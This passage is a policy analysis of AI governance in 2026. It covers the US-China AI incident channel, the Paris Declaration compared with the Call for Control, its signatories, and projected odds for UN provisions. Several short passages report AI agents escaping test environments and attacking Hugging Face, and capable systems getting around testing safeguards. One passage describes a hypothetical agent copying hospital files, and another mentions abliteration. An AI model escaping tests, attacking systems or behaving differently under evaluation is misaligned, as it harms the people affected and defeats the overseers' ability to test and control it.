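### Washington and Beijing make their own arrangement

Xi's state visit to the United States began on the day of the Council meeting. By the time it ended two days later, the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, neither of which depends on the UN or any third country.

The White House announced this late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own version the next day. That document, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists the AI agreement seventh, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. Each side described the AI agreement in three sentences, and ChinaTechNews.com's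 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together.

The versions differ only in the name of the technology. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so if Chinese officials did agree to the new name, they dropped it within a day.

The other terms lack detail. The two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

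Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had worked on the channel with Chinese officials in the days before the summit. On 10 November he said the talks due in Shenzhen would cover testing methods as well as a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

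Older agreements were clearer about when governments had to notify each other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI equivalent would have to settle harder cases. For example, a Chinese company's agent might escape from a test and copy patient files from an American hospital, and its developer might shut it down within the hour. The company may not know whose files they were, and its government may not want to admit the escape. Without a definition of an incident, either government could decide that this one does not count.

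Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying first that humans would be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" would start without one. A single drone that picks its own target would break the first commitment but probably not the second. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so even the narrower commitment would go further than what the two countries had already accepted.

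Bessent saw no conflict between these arrangements and the race for better models. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and his government had tightened chip restrictions on China only days earlier. This rivalry makes a modest channel more believable than a broad agreement, because each side can use it without trusting the other much.

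The channel between Washington and Beijing could cover most serious incidents, because most of the companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, but no other government would hear about them through it. If an American model broke into a Kenyan ministry's computer systems, Kenya would learn of the incident only if somebody chose to share the information. The shared reporting in the Call for Control, which Kenya signed, was meant to include countries like Kenya.

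### Nine governments and nine companies in Paris

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and the signatories. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which could be confused with a French cyber security initiative called the "Paris Call" since 2018.

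Companies signed the Paris statement alongside governments, whereas in the Call leaders had addressed companies. The signatories wrote that they were building on the Call, the Council meeting, the G7's principles for AI developers and the voluntary Frontier Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. They also restated much of the Call in different words.

| Subject | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
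|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies should make it "mandatory" | No separate promise, but signatories commit to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Outside evaluators | Should have "sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers will "support the evaluation of models" where appropriate |
| Test results | More transparency in general | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
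| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious ones | Signatories "recognize the value" of common categories and timely sharing |
| International body | UN members should explore an institution | Signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Verification | One of the institution's tasks | An urgent priority in the introduction, with no commitment to match |
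| Capability thresholds | States should meet when a model crosses one | Nothing |
| Shutting models down | Nothing specific | Developers will build ways to do it, including during training and internal use |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels |
| Liability | Nothing | Governments "recognize the need" for clear rules on large-scale damage |
| Other regions | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation | More accessible evaluation methods and results |
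| Bans | None | None |

The two clauses on international bodies differ in subject as well as strength. In the Call, leaders had in mind a general institution for frontier AI, overseen by UN members. The "cooperation mechanism" in the Paris statement appears in a paragraph on incident reporting and would apparently cover only that. The signatories gave no future task to the UN.

In Paris, developers qualified their promise on outside evaluators three times in one sentence. They will support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that now lets a government institute test a model for two weeks before release can keep that arrangement unchanged, and a company that allows no outside evaluation can reply that it has no existing arrangement.

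The promise of "strict compliance" with national standards is firmer. It applies throughout a model's life and includes independent evaluation. Its effect depends on which country regulates the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the United States did not sign, so the signatories cannot oblige it to write standards for those two companies. A British or French authority could still set standards for models on its own market.

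The Paris text goes further than the Call in its vocabulary. Its signatories named "model misalignment, including loss of control" as a risk for evaluators to address, along with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The United States and China had both left loss of control out of their 2024 UN resolutions. The heads of nine governments and nine companies have now accepted the phrase, so a future sponsor can cite it, though it is not agreed language at the UN.

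Neither group of leaders mentioned military AI, so their statements do not exempt it as the Assembly's civilian resolutions do. A company's promise to build shutdown mechanisms extends to whatever is within its control. The company could argue that this includes a model it runs for an army, but the army could argue that the company does not control a model on the army's computers.

### Who signed, and who stayed away

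Five countries signed both texts. France, Japan and the United Kingdom, all rich countries with their own AI institutes or companies, signed only in Paris. Fifteen countries on the Call's list did not sign the Paris text.

| Signed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| The Call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
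| The Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

That makes 24 countries in all, or 12 per cent of UN members. The Commission's president signed the Call but not the Declaration. Germany's absence from the Declaration is odd, since its chancellor had signed the Call and a German company, Black Forest Labs, signed the Declaration. A government may not have signed because it objected, because its leader was elsewhere that day, or because France did not invite it.

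Google is the most conspicuous absence among the companies, since it makes some of the strongest models in the world and its AI laboratory is headquartered in London. Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI did not sign either, nor did any Chinese developer. All four American companies, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, were among the 16 that made the Seoul commitments in 2024, so their absence does not mean that they reject every promise of this kind.

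Five of the nine companies in Paris had also been in that first group: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other four are less obvious choices for a declaration on frontier models. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes video avatars, Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, and Domyn, an Italian company, sells AI to regulated industries such as banking. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only signatories whose own models are clearly at the frontier. The total of nine therefore overstates the declaration's support among frontier developers, but two of the three leading American laboratories are still a large share of the companies that matter most.

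The Seoul commitments also partly explain a gap in the Paris text. In Seoul, each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable without further safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Companies were therefore already setting their own capability thresholds. In the Call, leaders wanted states to come together when a model crossed a threshold. Nobody took up that idea in Paris, so companies still set the thresholds and can move them.

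### Dilution or detail

The Declaration can reasonably be read as a retreat on the clauses that would have bound companies most. Within seven weeks, "mandatory" testing had become evaluation "as appropriate", the proposal for an institution had become a question about whether a mechanism would help, and the thresholds had been dropped. Five governments signed both texts, accepting the stronger wording first. The Declaration also has no deadline, monitoring body or penalty, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment.

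The timing suggests that the companies were the reason for the qualifications. A government that wants a signature from OpenAI or Anthropic has to accept wording that the company's lawyers will approve, much as the sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty accepted wording that large exporters would sign. The phrase "existing practices and arrangements" seems like something a lawyer would request, and the second half of the sentence on open models is about preserving their benefits, which suits Hugging Face and Mistral. No drafts are public, however, and governments with AI companies to protect may have wanted the same qualifications.

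People who see progress can answer that the two texts serve different purposes. The leaders in the Call made demands of others that placed no burden on themselves, while the companies in Paris made promises in their own names, some of them specific enough to check. Anyone can see whether a signatory has published evaluation findings in a standard format and whether the repository exists. A journalist or an employee can ask a company how it would stop a model during training and who has the authority to do it.

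The shutdown clause also covers a danger that the Call's testing clause misses. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got out of test environments, so a rule about tests before release would not have caught them. A duty to be able to stop a model "during training and internal use" does apply at that stage, but it would help only if someone noticed the problem in time. It therefore matters that the signatories also listed real-time monitoring as a requirement of good company governance.

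Whistleblower protection is also a real addition, because staff are often the only people outside management who know what an unreleased model has done. But it is a smaller concession than it seems, since a Californian law signed in September 2025 already protected such staff and provided for reports of serious incidents to the state. The same is true of several Paris promises, which matter more for companies and countries that had no such rules than for the large American laboratories.

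On balance, the Declaration is weaker than the Call on authority over companies but stronger on their everyday practice. Later drafters can still use the Call's demands, because its signatories did not withdraw them and the Paris signatories cited it with approval. The danger for the Call's supporters is that a later drafter who wants industry on board will start from the Paris wording, because companies have already accepted it, and so choose "as appropriate" over "mandatory".

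### Who would hold the gate

Some governments without frontier AI companies, including Pakistan, fear that safety rules will let a few rich countries and their companies decide who may build or use advanced AI. Pakistan held an elected seat on the Security Council in 2026 and signed neither text.

The fear has a practical basis. If governments required tests by "qualified" evaluators, someone would have to decide who qualified, and most of the experienced institutes are in wealthy countries. A university in Lahore that adapted an open model for Urdu speakers might have to send it abroad for approval, or find that the original was no longer available. In Paris the developers acknowledged the risk from people who strip the safeguards out of open models, a technique known as abliteration. Sensible rules against it could still fall hardest on users who cannot afford the closed models that American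 companies sell by subscription.

Supporters of the Call can reply that its requests concern frontier models, which very few companies can afford to build, and that a serious accident would also harm countries that had stayed out of the talks. Kenya, South Africa and, in Paris, Sierra Leone apparently found this persuasive enough to sign. The leaders in the Call also promised not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they attached no money to that promise. Poorer countries already had reason to doubt unfunded promises, because the first Global Dialogue had left their travel costs to voluntary donors.

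Some richer countries also worry about gatekeeping. In his speech to the Assembly in September, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and be able to audit the systems it uses instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". France has a national company, Mistral, and the money to build an audit office. For a country like Sierra Leone, the Paris promise most likely to help soon is the public repository of evaluation findings, because a small ministry could read it for free. The signatories have so far said only what the repository "could" contain.

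## December 2026: what the three precedents suggest for each frontier AI provision

The next scheduled occasion for new UN wording on AI governance is the review of the Global Digital Compact, in the General Assembly session that runs from September 2027 to September 2028. The table gives rough odds for what states will have adopted by the end of that session. They are judgements based on a few cases in peace mediation, small arms and cyber security, and on the AI texts since 2024. Someone who reads those cases differently could reasonably move most of the figures by ten points.

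| Provision | Closest precedent | Likely UN wording | A stronger result, and its odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The 11 cyber norms | States encourage developers to test "as appropriate" | Agreement on which test results should stop a release: 10% |
| Incident reporting | The cyber contact directory | States share information voluntarily | A common definition of a serious incident: 20% |
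| International institution | The Global Mechanism on cyber security | States meet regularly and exchange views | A duty to meet when a model crosses a threshold: 15%. Inspectors: 3% |
| Bans | Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty | States condemn uses that are already illegal | A ban on building some type of system, accepted by the United States and China: 5% |
| Access for poorer countries | Training in the cyber talks | States promise skills and technology "on mutually agreed terms" | Money from the UN's regular budget on a serious scale: 10% |

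### Testing before release

Assembly members already encouraged testing in the American resolution of March 2024, so the sponsor of a testing norm would be asking them to repeat this and name frontier models. The Assembly endorsed the 2015 cyber norms within six months because they were voluntary, and a decade of further talks added no new norms. States would probably also accept a testing norm quickly, then spend years on guidance for applying it.

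The harder argument is about what happens after a bad test result. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives an untrained person usable help towards a nerve agent in two attempts out of ten. If the rule only requires a test, the company has complied and can release the model. Arms Trade Treaty negotiators had the same problem. They agreed that officials should assess the risk of a sale, but most of them lost the argument over how much risk should stop one. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the companies that signed in Paris accepted no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked teeth.

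Every government could accept a testing norm, but only a few have an institute that can test a frontier model. The others would depend on companies or foreign evaluators. The wording is likely to be weak. It is much less clear whether the United States would allow the text to be adopted without a vote, since it opposed the Scientific Panel's members six months after accepting the Panel. A federal law that required testing would improve the odds, because the norm would then require no change in US law. In the 2001 small arms talks, American diplomats refused wording that others could use to demand such changes.

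### Incident reporting

The United States and China have promised each other a channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) notes that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Both governments seem to want alerts mainly to avoid misunderstandings, which requires much less disclosure than a system for learning from accidents. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the two leaders went further in Shenzhen, but it lists no guardrails. It also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

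The directory of cyber contacts is the best precedent for warning other governments about AI incidents. States accepted it because it gave them someone to call without obliging them to admit anything. An AI version would name an official in each country who can receive a warning about, for example, an escaped AI agent. The 2015 norm on requests for help is a less encouraging precedent, because the experts limited it to "appropriate" requests. States will probably promise to share news of "serious" AI incidents but let each government decide which ones qualify.

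A directory would at least be fast. EconoTimes reports that Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the Security Council in November that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly found software weakness into a working attack. If a model is searching for such weaknesses, a warning that takes a week to get through a foreign ministry is nearly useless.

A common definition is more likely than most of the stronger results in the table, because both Bengio and the companies have reasons to want one. A developer that sells in 40 countries would rather fill in one form than 40. But a definition does not make anyone report, and even among members of the Arms Trade Treaty, who have a legal duty to file reports, many still file late.

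### An institution that can verify and convene

The Call for Control combines three powers in one request: setting standards, verifying compliance and convening states. The power to convene is the easiest to get because the Assembly can meet without anyone's permission. Under its rules of procedure, the Secretary-General must convene a special session within 15 days if a majority of members requests one, so 97 governments could already force a meeting about a dangerous model. A threshold clause would remove the need to collect 97 requests, which matters if the model is changing hands that week.

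The cyber talks suggest that this could take years and that inspections would be dropped. The Global Mechanism took six years to get from proposal to first substantive plenary. It meets on a fixed schedule and has no inspectors.

The peace talks in El Salvador produced UN verification because each side wanted someone to watch the other. The United States and China may come to want the same, but they would probably arrange it between themselves first and might never involve the UN.

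China is the large power most likely to join a UN institution. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Xiong'an Vision, a Chinese document of October 2026, advocates AI regulation centred on the UN. But China also has its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 signatories according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), more than the 20 countries behind the Call. Because China can set standards through this Shanghai-based organization, it has less need to fight for them at the UN. The most plausible UN body would therefore include China and most developing countries but not the United States, and it would have no power to carry out inspections.

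### Bans

Russia asked for a legal regime against information weapons in 1998 but got a resolution that expressed concern. The sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty got bans in Article 6, partly because the bans covered sales that were mostly illegal already, such as sales that break a UN embargo. An AI ban on conduct that is mostly illegal already is quite possible, and Amodei's proposal on biological weapons would fit.

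A ban on building something new is different, because the countries able to build it have to give up an option. Transformer counts ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state among the backers of the red lines campaign. Óscar Arias's 1997 code on arms sales also had Nobel laureates behind it, but states took 16 years to adopt a treaty that omitted the code's toughest tests. Given that record, the campaign's 15-month deadline was never realistic.

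Blinding lasers are the best counterexample. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them widely, and China, Russia and the United States all later joined. The ban worked because no major power much wanted the weapon. Campaigners can fairly argue that nobody wants an AI system that its operators cannot switch off, either. But a government can decide not to buy a laser, whereas a company might build an uncontrollable system by accident while trying to build a useful one. A ban would then have to cover the risky research, which companies and governments do want.

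### Access for poorer countries

The provision on skills and technology has had the most support and the least funding. Nearly every state will support such wording, as more than 140 did by co-sponsoring China's resolution in 2024, although the United States may now object to some of it. Governments have been much slower to pay, as Zambia's complaint about the next Global Dialogue shows.

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, the Chinese share at 15 and the EU's at 5. That leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else, including rich countries such as Japan, and a few workshops will not change this distribution.

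A country that rents foreign models gets access but becomes dependent on its suppliers. Uppsala University (2026) describes a memo warning that suppliers could restrict a service or hold back their best models. The memo proposes that mid-sized economies instead pool their chips, energy, data and researchers to build frontier models together. The Blueprint calls these countries "AI bridge powers". A country like Sierra Leone has little to put into the pool, so this option does not help it much.

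Poorer countries could realistically get a clause like the one India won in the Arms Trade Treaty to protect its defence contracts. It would prevent a supplier from citing a new safety rule as a reason to cut off a hospital system overnight. The sponsors of a safety text would give up very little by including it and might gain dozens of votes.

### One clause, three routes

Suppose a UN institution already exists, and Norway and Finland turn the Call's threshold idea into a single sentence: if a developer's tests show that a model can carry out a complete cyberattack on critical infrastructure without human help, the developer's government will inform the institution within three days, and the institution will convene all member states within two weeks.

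When a text needs the consensus of all 193 states, the President of the General Assembly appoints co-facilitators, who can leave the provision out of the zero draft to keep the talks manageable. If they include it, any delegation can put it in brackets. The United States would probably strike out the institution, and China might accept the meeting but refuse to report results from its own laboratories. The co-facilitators would then find no agreed language on thresholds. They would limit the text to non-military AI, as usual, which would exclude any model that an army tests for itself. During the silence procedure, a single government could still force them to delete whatever remained.

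**Majority vote.** Here Norway and Finland control the draft and can ignore a lone objector. If 95 states vote for the text, 25 vote against and 60 abstain, it passes with 79 per cent of the votes cast. That would be enough even if opponents persuaded the Assembly to treat cyberattacks on power grids as a question of peace and security, which requires a two-thirds majority. The developing countries in the G77 would have the most influence. They might ask for an access clause in return for their votes, or back an amendment that changes "three days" to "in a timely manner".

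After the vote, the Assembly could carry out only half of the sentence itself. It can instruct its own institution to hold a meeting, and the United States could not prevent that, though it could withhold money. But the Assembly can only recommend that a government report a test result, and the United States and China, which together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, could both ignore the recommendation.

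**Small-group declaration.** A host government writes the text and chooses the guests. If it invites only governments that already agree, the sentence could survive unchanged, but few of them would have a frontier developer to report on. If it also wants OpenAI and Anthropic to sign, their lawyers can weaken the text more than they could through the UN. But the companies that see the test results first would then make the promise themselves, which isn't possible under either UN route.

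| Route | Who can weaken the sentence most | What probably survives | Who has promised what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any one state | States may share views on major advances in civilian AI | Every government, almost nothing |
| Majority vote | Undecided voters, mainly developing countries | The meeting, plus a request to report | The institution must meet. Governments that voted yes have a political duty to report |
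| Declaration | Companies whose signatures the host wants | Companies report "where appropriate", with no meeting of all states | The signatories, on their reputation |

A treaty has an official depositary that keeps the list of signatories, but it can be unclear who signed a declaration. The version posted by the Government of the Netherlands lists nine countries and nine companies for Paris, but a day after the meeting Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

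The sponsors could also combine the routes by getting companies to promise the reports in a declaration and then asking the Assembly to vote only on the meeting. That would lose less than any single route, but if the companies later dropped their promise, the meeting would have nothing to discuss.

### Where the precedents stop helping

Private companies hold the models. Arms makers are private too, but they need export licences, so a treaty that told governments how to license sales also affected the companies. No such licence exists for most frontier models. AI companies also behave differently from arms makers in public. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of major AI firms pleading with the UN to set controls on their own technology. That could make stronger wording easier to get than the arms record suggests. The Paris text is a reason for caution, since the companies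 were enthusiastic about rules in general, but the clause on letting outsiders test their models was qualified with "as appropriate".

The arms trade is spread out enough that a treaty without the United States still covers a good share of it. The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, so an AI agreement without them would cover very little of the frontier. But the chip supply chain gives some smaller countries leverage that no group of friends had. The Netherlands, which signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, is home to ASML, the dominant maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government made export licences depend on safety tests in the buyer's data centres, that would have more effect than most UN resolutions, but it would also anger the United States and China. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, is not a UN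 member and would have no seat in a UN verification body.

UN texts take years to negotiate, while model capabilities change within months. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect eight years after the first Assembly vote on it. Even the Scientific Panel, which was quick by UN standards, took 17 months from the decision to create it to the appointment of its members. If diplomats write a threshold today as a number of computing operations, it could be obsolete before the vote, because developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power. EU law partly solves this by letting the European Commission update the number without reopening the law. The Scientific Panel is the natural body to do this at the UN, but states have told it not to prescribe anything.

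Speed can sometimes help agreement. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by November company heads were promising to build shutdown mechanisms for models in training. The cyber talks had no public incident of that kind in which the culprit was identified and cooperated. A worse accident could make the odds in the table look far too low within a week.

Compliance with a clause about training runs is easier to check than compliance with the cyber norms. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre with a large power supply, and inspectors could find one much as they find a tank factory, so such a clause is closer to arms control. A clause about use is closer to the cyber norms, because a finished model is as hard to track as any other software. The leaders also noted, in the text posted by the President of the Republic of Finland, that capable systems had got around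 testing safeguards. An inspector who reruns a test may therefore not learn what the model would do elsewhere.

### Why governments choose informal groups

In the mainly theoretical paper *Organization without delegation*, Vabulas and Snidal (2013) explain why states often prefer bodies without a treaty or a permanent secretariat, such as the G7 and the G20. They argue that governments choose informal bodies when they want speed, control over information and the freedom to change course, or when they are unsure what the problem is. In their account, governments accept formal organisations when they need firm commitments, collective oversight and staff.

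This fits the AI record well. A channel for incidents needs speed and discretion, so an informal arrangement suits it. Verification needs staff with a right of entry, which only a formal body can give them. The leaders in the Call therefore used the least formal instrument available to ask for the most formal kind of institution. Their group does not meet Vabulas and Snidal's definition of an informal organisation, whose members meet regularly, because they had not set a date to meet again.

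*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane 2014) describes two strategies for governments that dislike an existing institution. In "regime shifting" they take the subject to another existing body that suits them better, and in "competitive regime creation" they build a new one. France took frontier AI to the Security Council, which resembles regime shifting, though France had no quarrel with the Assembly's own talks. China's organisation in Shanghai is a plausible case of regime creation, although China says it supports the UN's role. Morse and Keohane say they offer a framework, not a theory that explains outcomes, so it can't be used to predict which body will win.

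There is still little research on the AI forums. The Center on International Cooperation distinguishes coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes, where it suggests the other efforts might eventually meet. Its description is useful but based on one week of diplomacy. The Paris Peace Forum's Blueprint, written by people who favour the project, argues that it is feasible. Neither publication was designed to test whether coalitions change what states do.

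### Do the great powers decide anyway?

Sceptics would say that coalitions only write down what the most powerful states would have accepted anyway. Drezner (2007) made this case more generally in *All Politics Is Global*, using examples such as internet governance, finance and genetically modified food. He found that global rules worked when the great economic powers, by which he meant the United States and the European Union, agreed. Without their agreement, treaties and organisations produced rival or empty standards.

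Much of the AI record supports the sceptics. *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, an Associated Press report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, presents the two consensus resolutions of 2024 as evidence that the United States and China both wanted to be key players and had cooperated. Both sponsors also left loss of control out of their resolutions. In 2026 Russia kept the word "negotiate" out of the Geneva report on autonomous weapons. Older cases that support the sceptics include Georgia, where the group of friends was as divided as the warring sides, and the Arms Trade Treaty, where the United States secured the word "overriding".

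But "great-power interests" do not predict a result when the great powers disagree. The United States has lost at the UN several times, over the arms treaty talks in 2006, the open working group on cyber security in 2018 and the Scientific Panel's members in 2026. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies two Chinese experts on the Panel, including Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist.

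Nor can a great power get whatever it wants by itself, as Russia found with its treaty on information security.

All the American defeats concerned procedure: whether to hold talks, who could join and who would sit on a panel. No coalition in these cases made a great power accept a duty it had refused. Washington may have accepted these defeats because little was at stake, but the 2006 vote did matter, because it kept the arms treaty alive until Washington was willing to negotiate. For frontier AI, this record suggests that American opposition will not stop a coalition from getting a meeting, a report or a definition through the Assembly, but will keep it from getting inspectors into American laboratories.

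### A way past deadlock, or a way to shut states out

Defenders of small groups argue that 193 governments cannot write a technical rule by consensus, and that most of them have no frontier developer to regulate. The Call was open for more leaders to endorse, so nobody is permanently excluded. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which still have no draft treaty after 12 years, are the obvious argument for trying a smaller group.

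Critics answer that signing a text later is a poor substitute for helping to write it. The cyber norms support their view, since opening the talks to every state changed none of the 11.

The subject of the talks may also depend on who takes part. The Elders, a group of former leaders chaired by Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, want a more inclusive dialogue with an essential role for the UN, and a definition of AI safety that covers social, political and economic effects. The leaders in the Call and in Paris focused on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Governments that fear mass unemployment or rigged elections more than loss of control might have written a different text.

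Universal meetings also exclude people in practice, since some governments may be unable to send anyone and the rest may get only a few minutes to speak. As a middle course, Eckersley (2012) proposed in *Moving forward in the climate negotiations* a small council of the most capable countries, those most responsible for climate change, and those most vulnerable to it.

None of the AI groups would meet Eckersley's standard. The Call and the Paris Declaration include Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone between them, but neither the United States nor China. The channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out every other country. A group that met the standard would need Trump's government to negotiate with countries that could outvote it, which is unlikely given his rejection of international control.

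The complaint about exclusion is more serious for some provisions than for others. When OpenAI and France promise to report their own incidents, governments that were left out lose nothing by their exclusion and may gain a warning. But when a small group bans everyone from releasing open models above a certain capability level, the ban applies to people the group never consulted.
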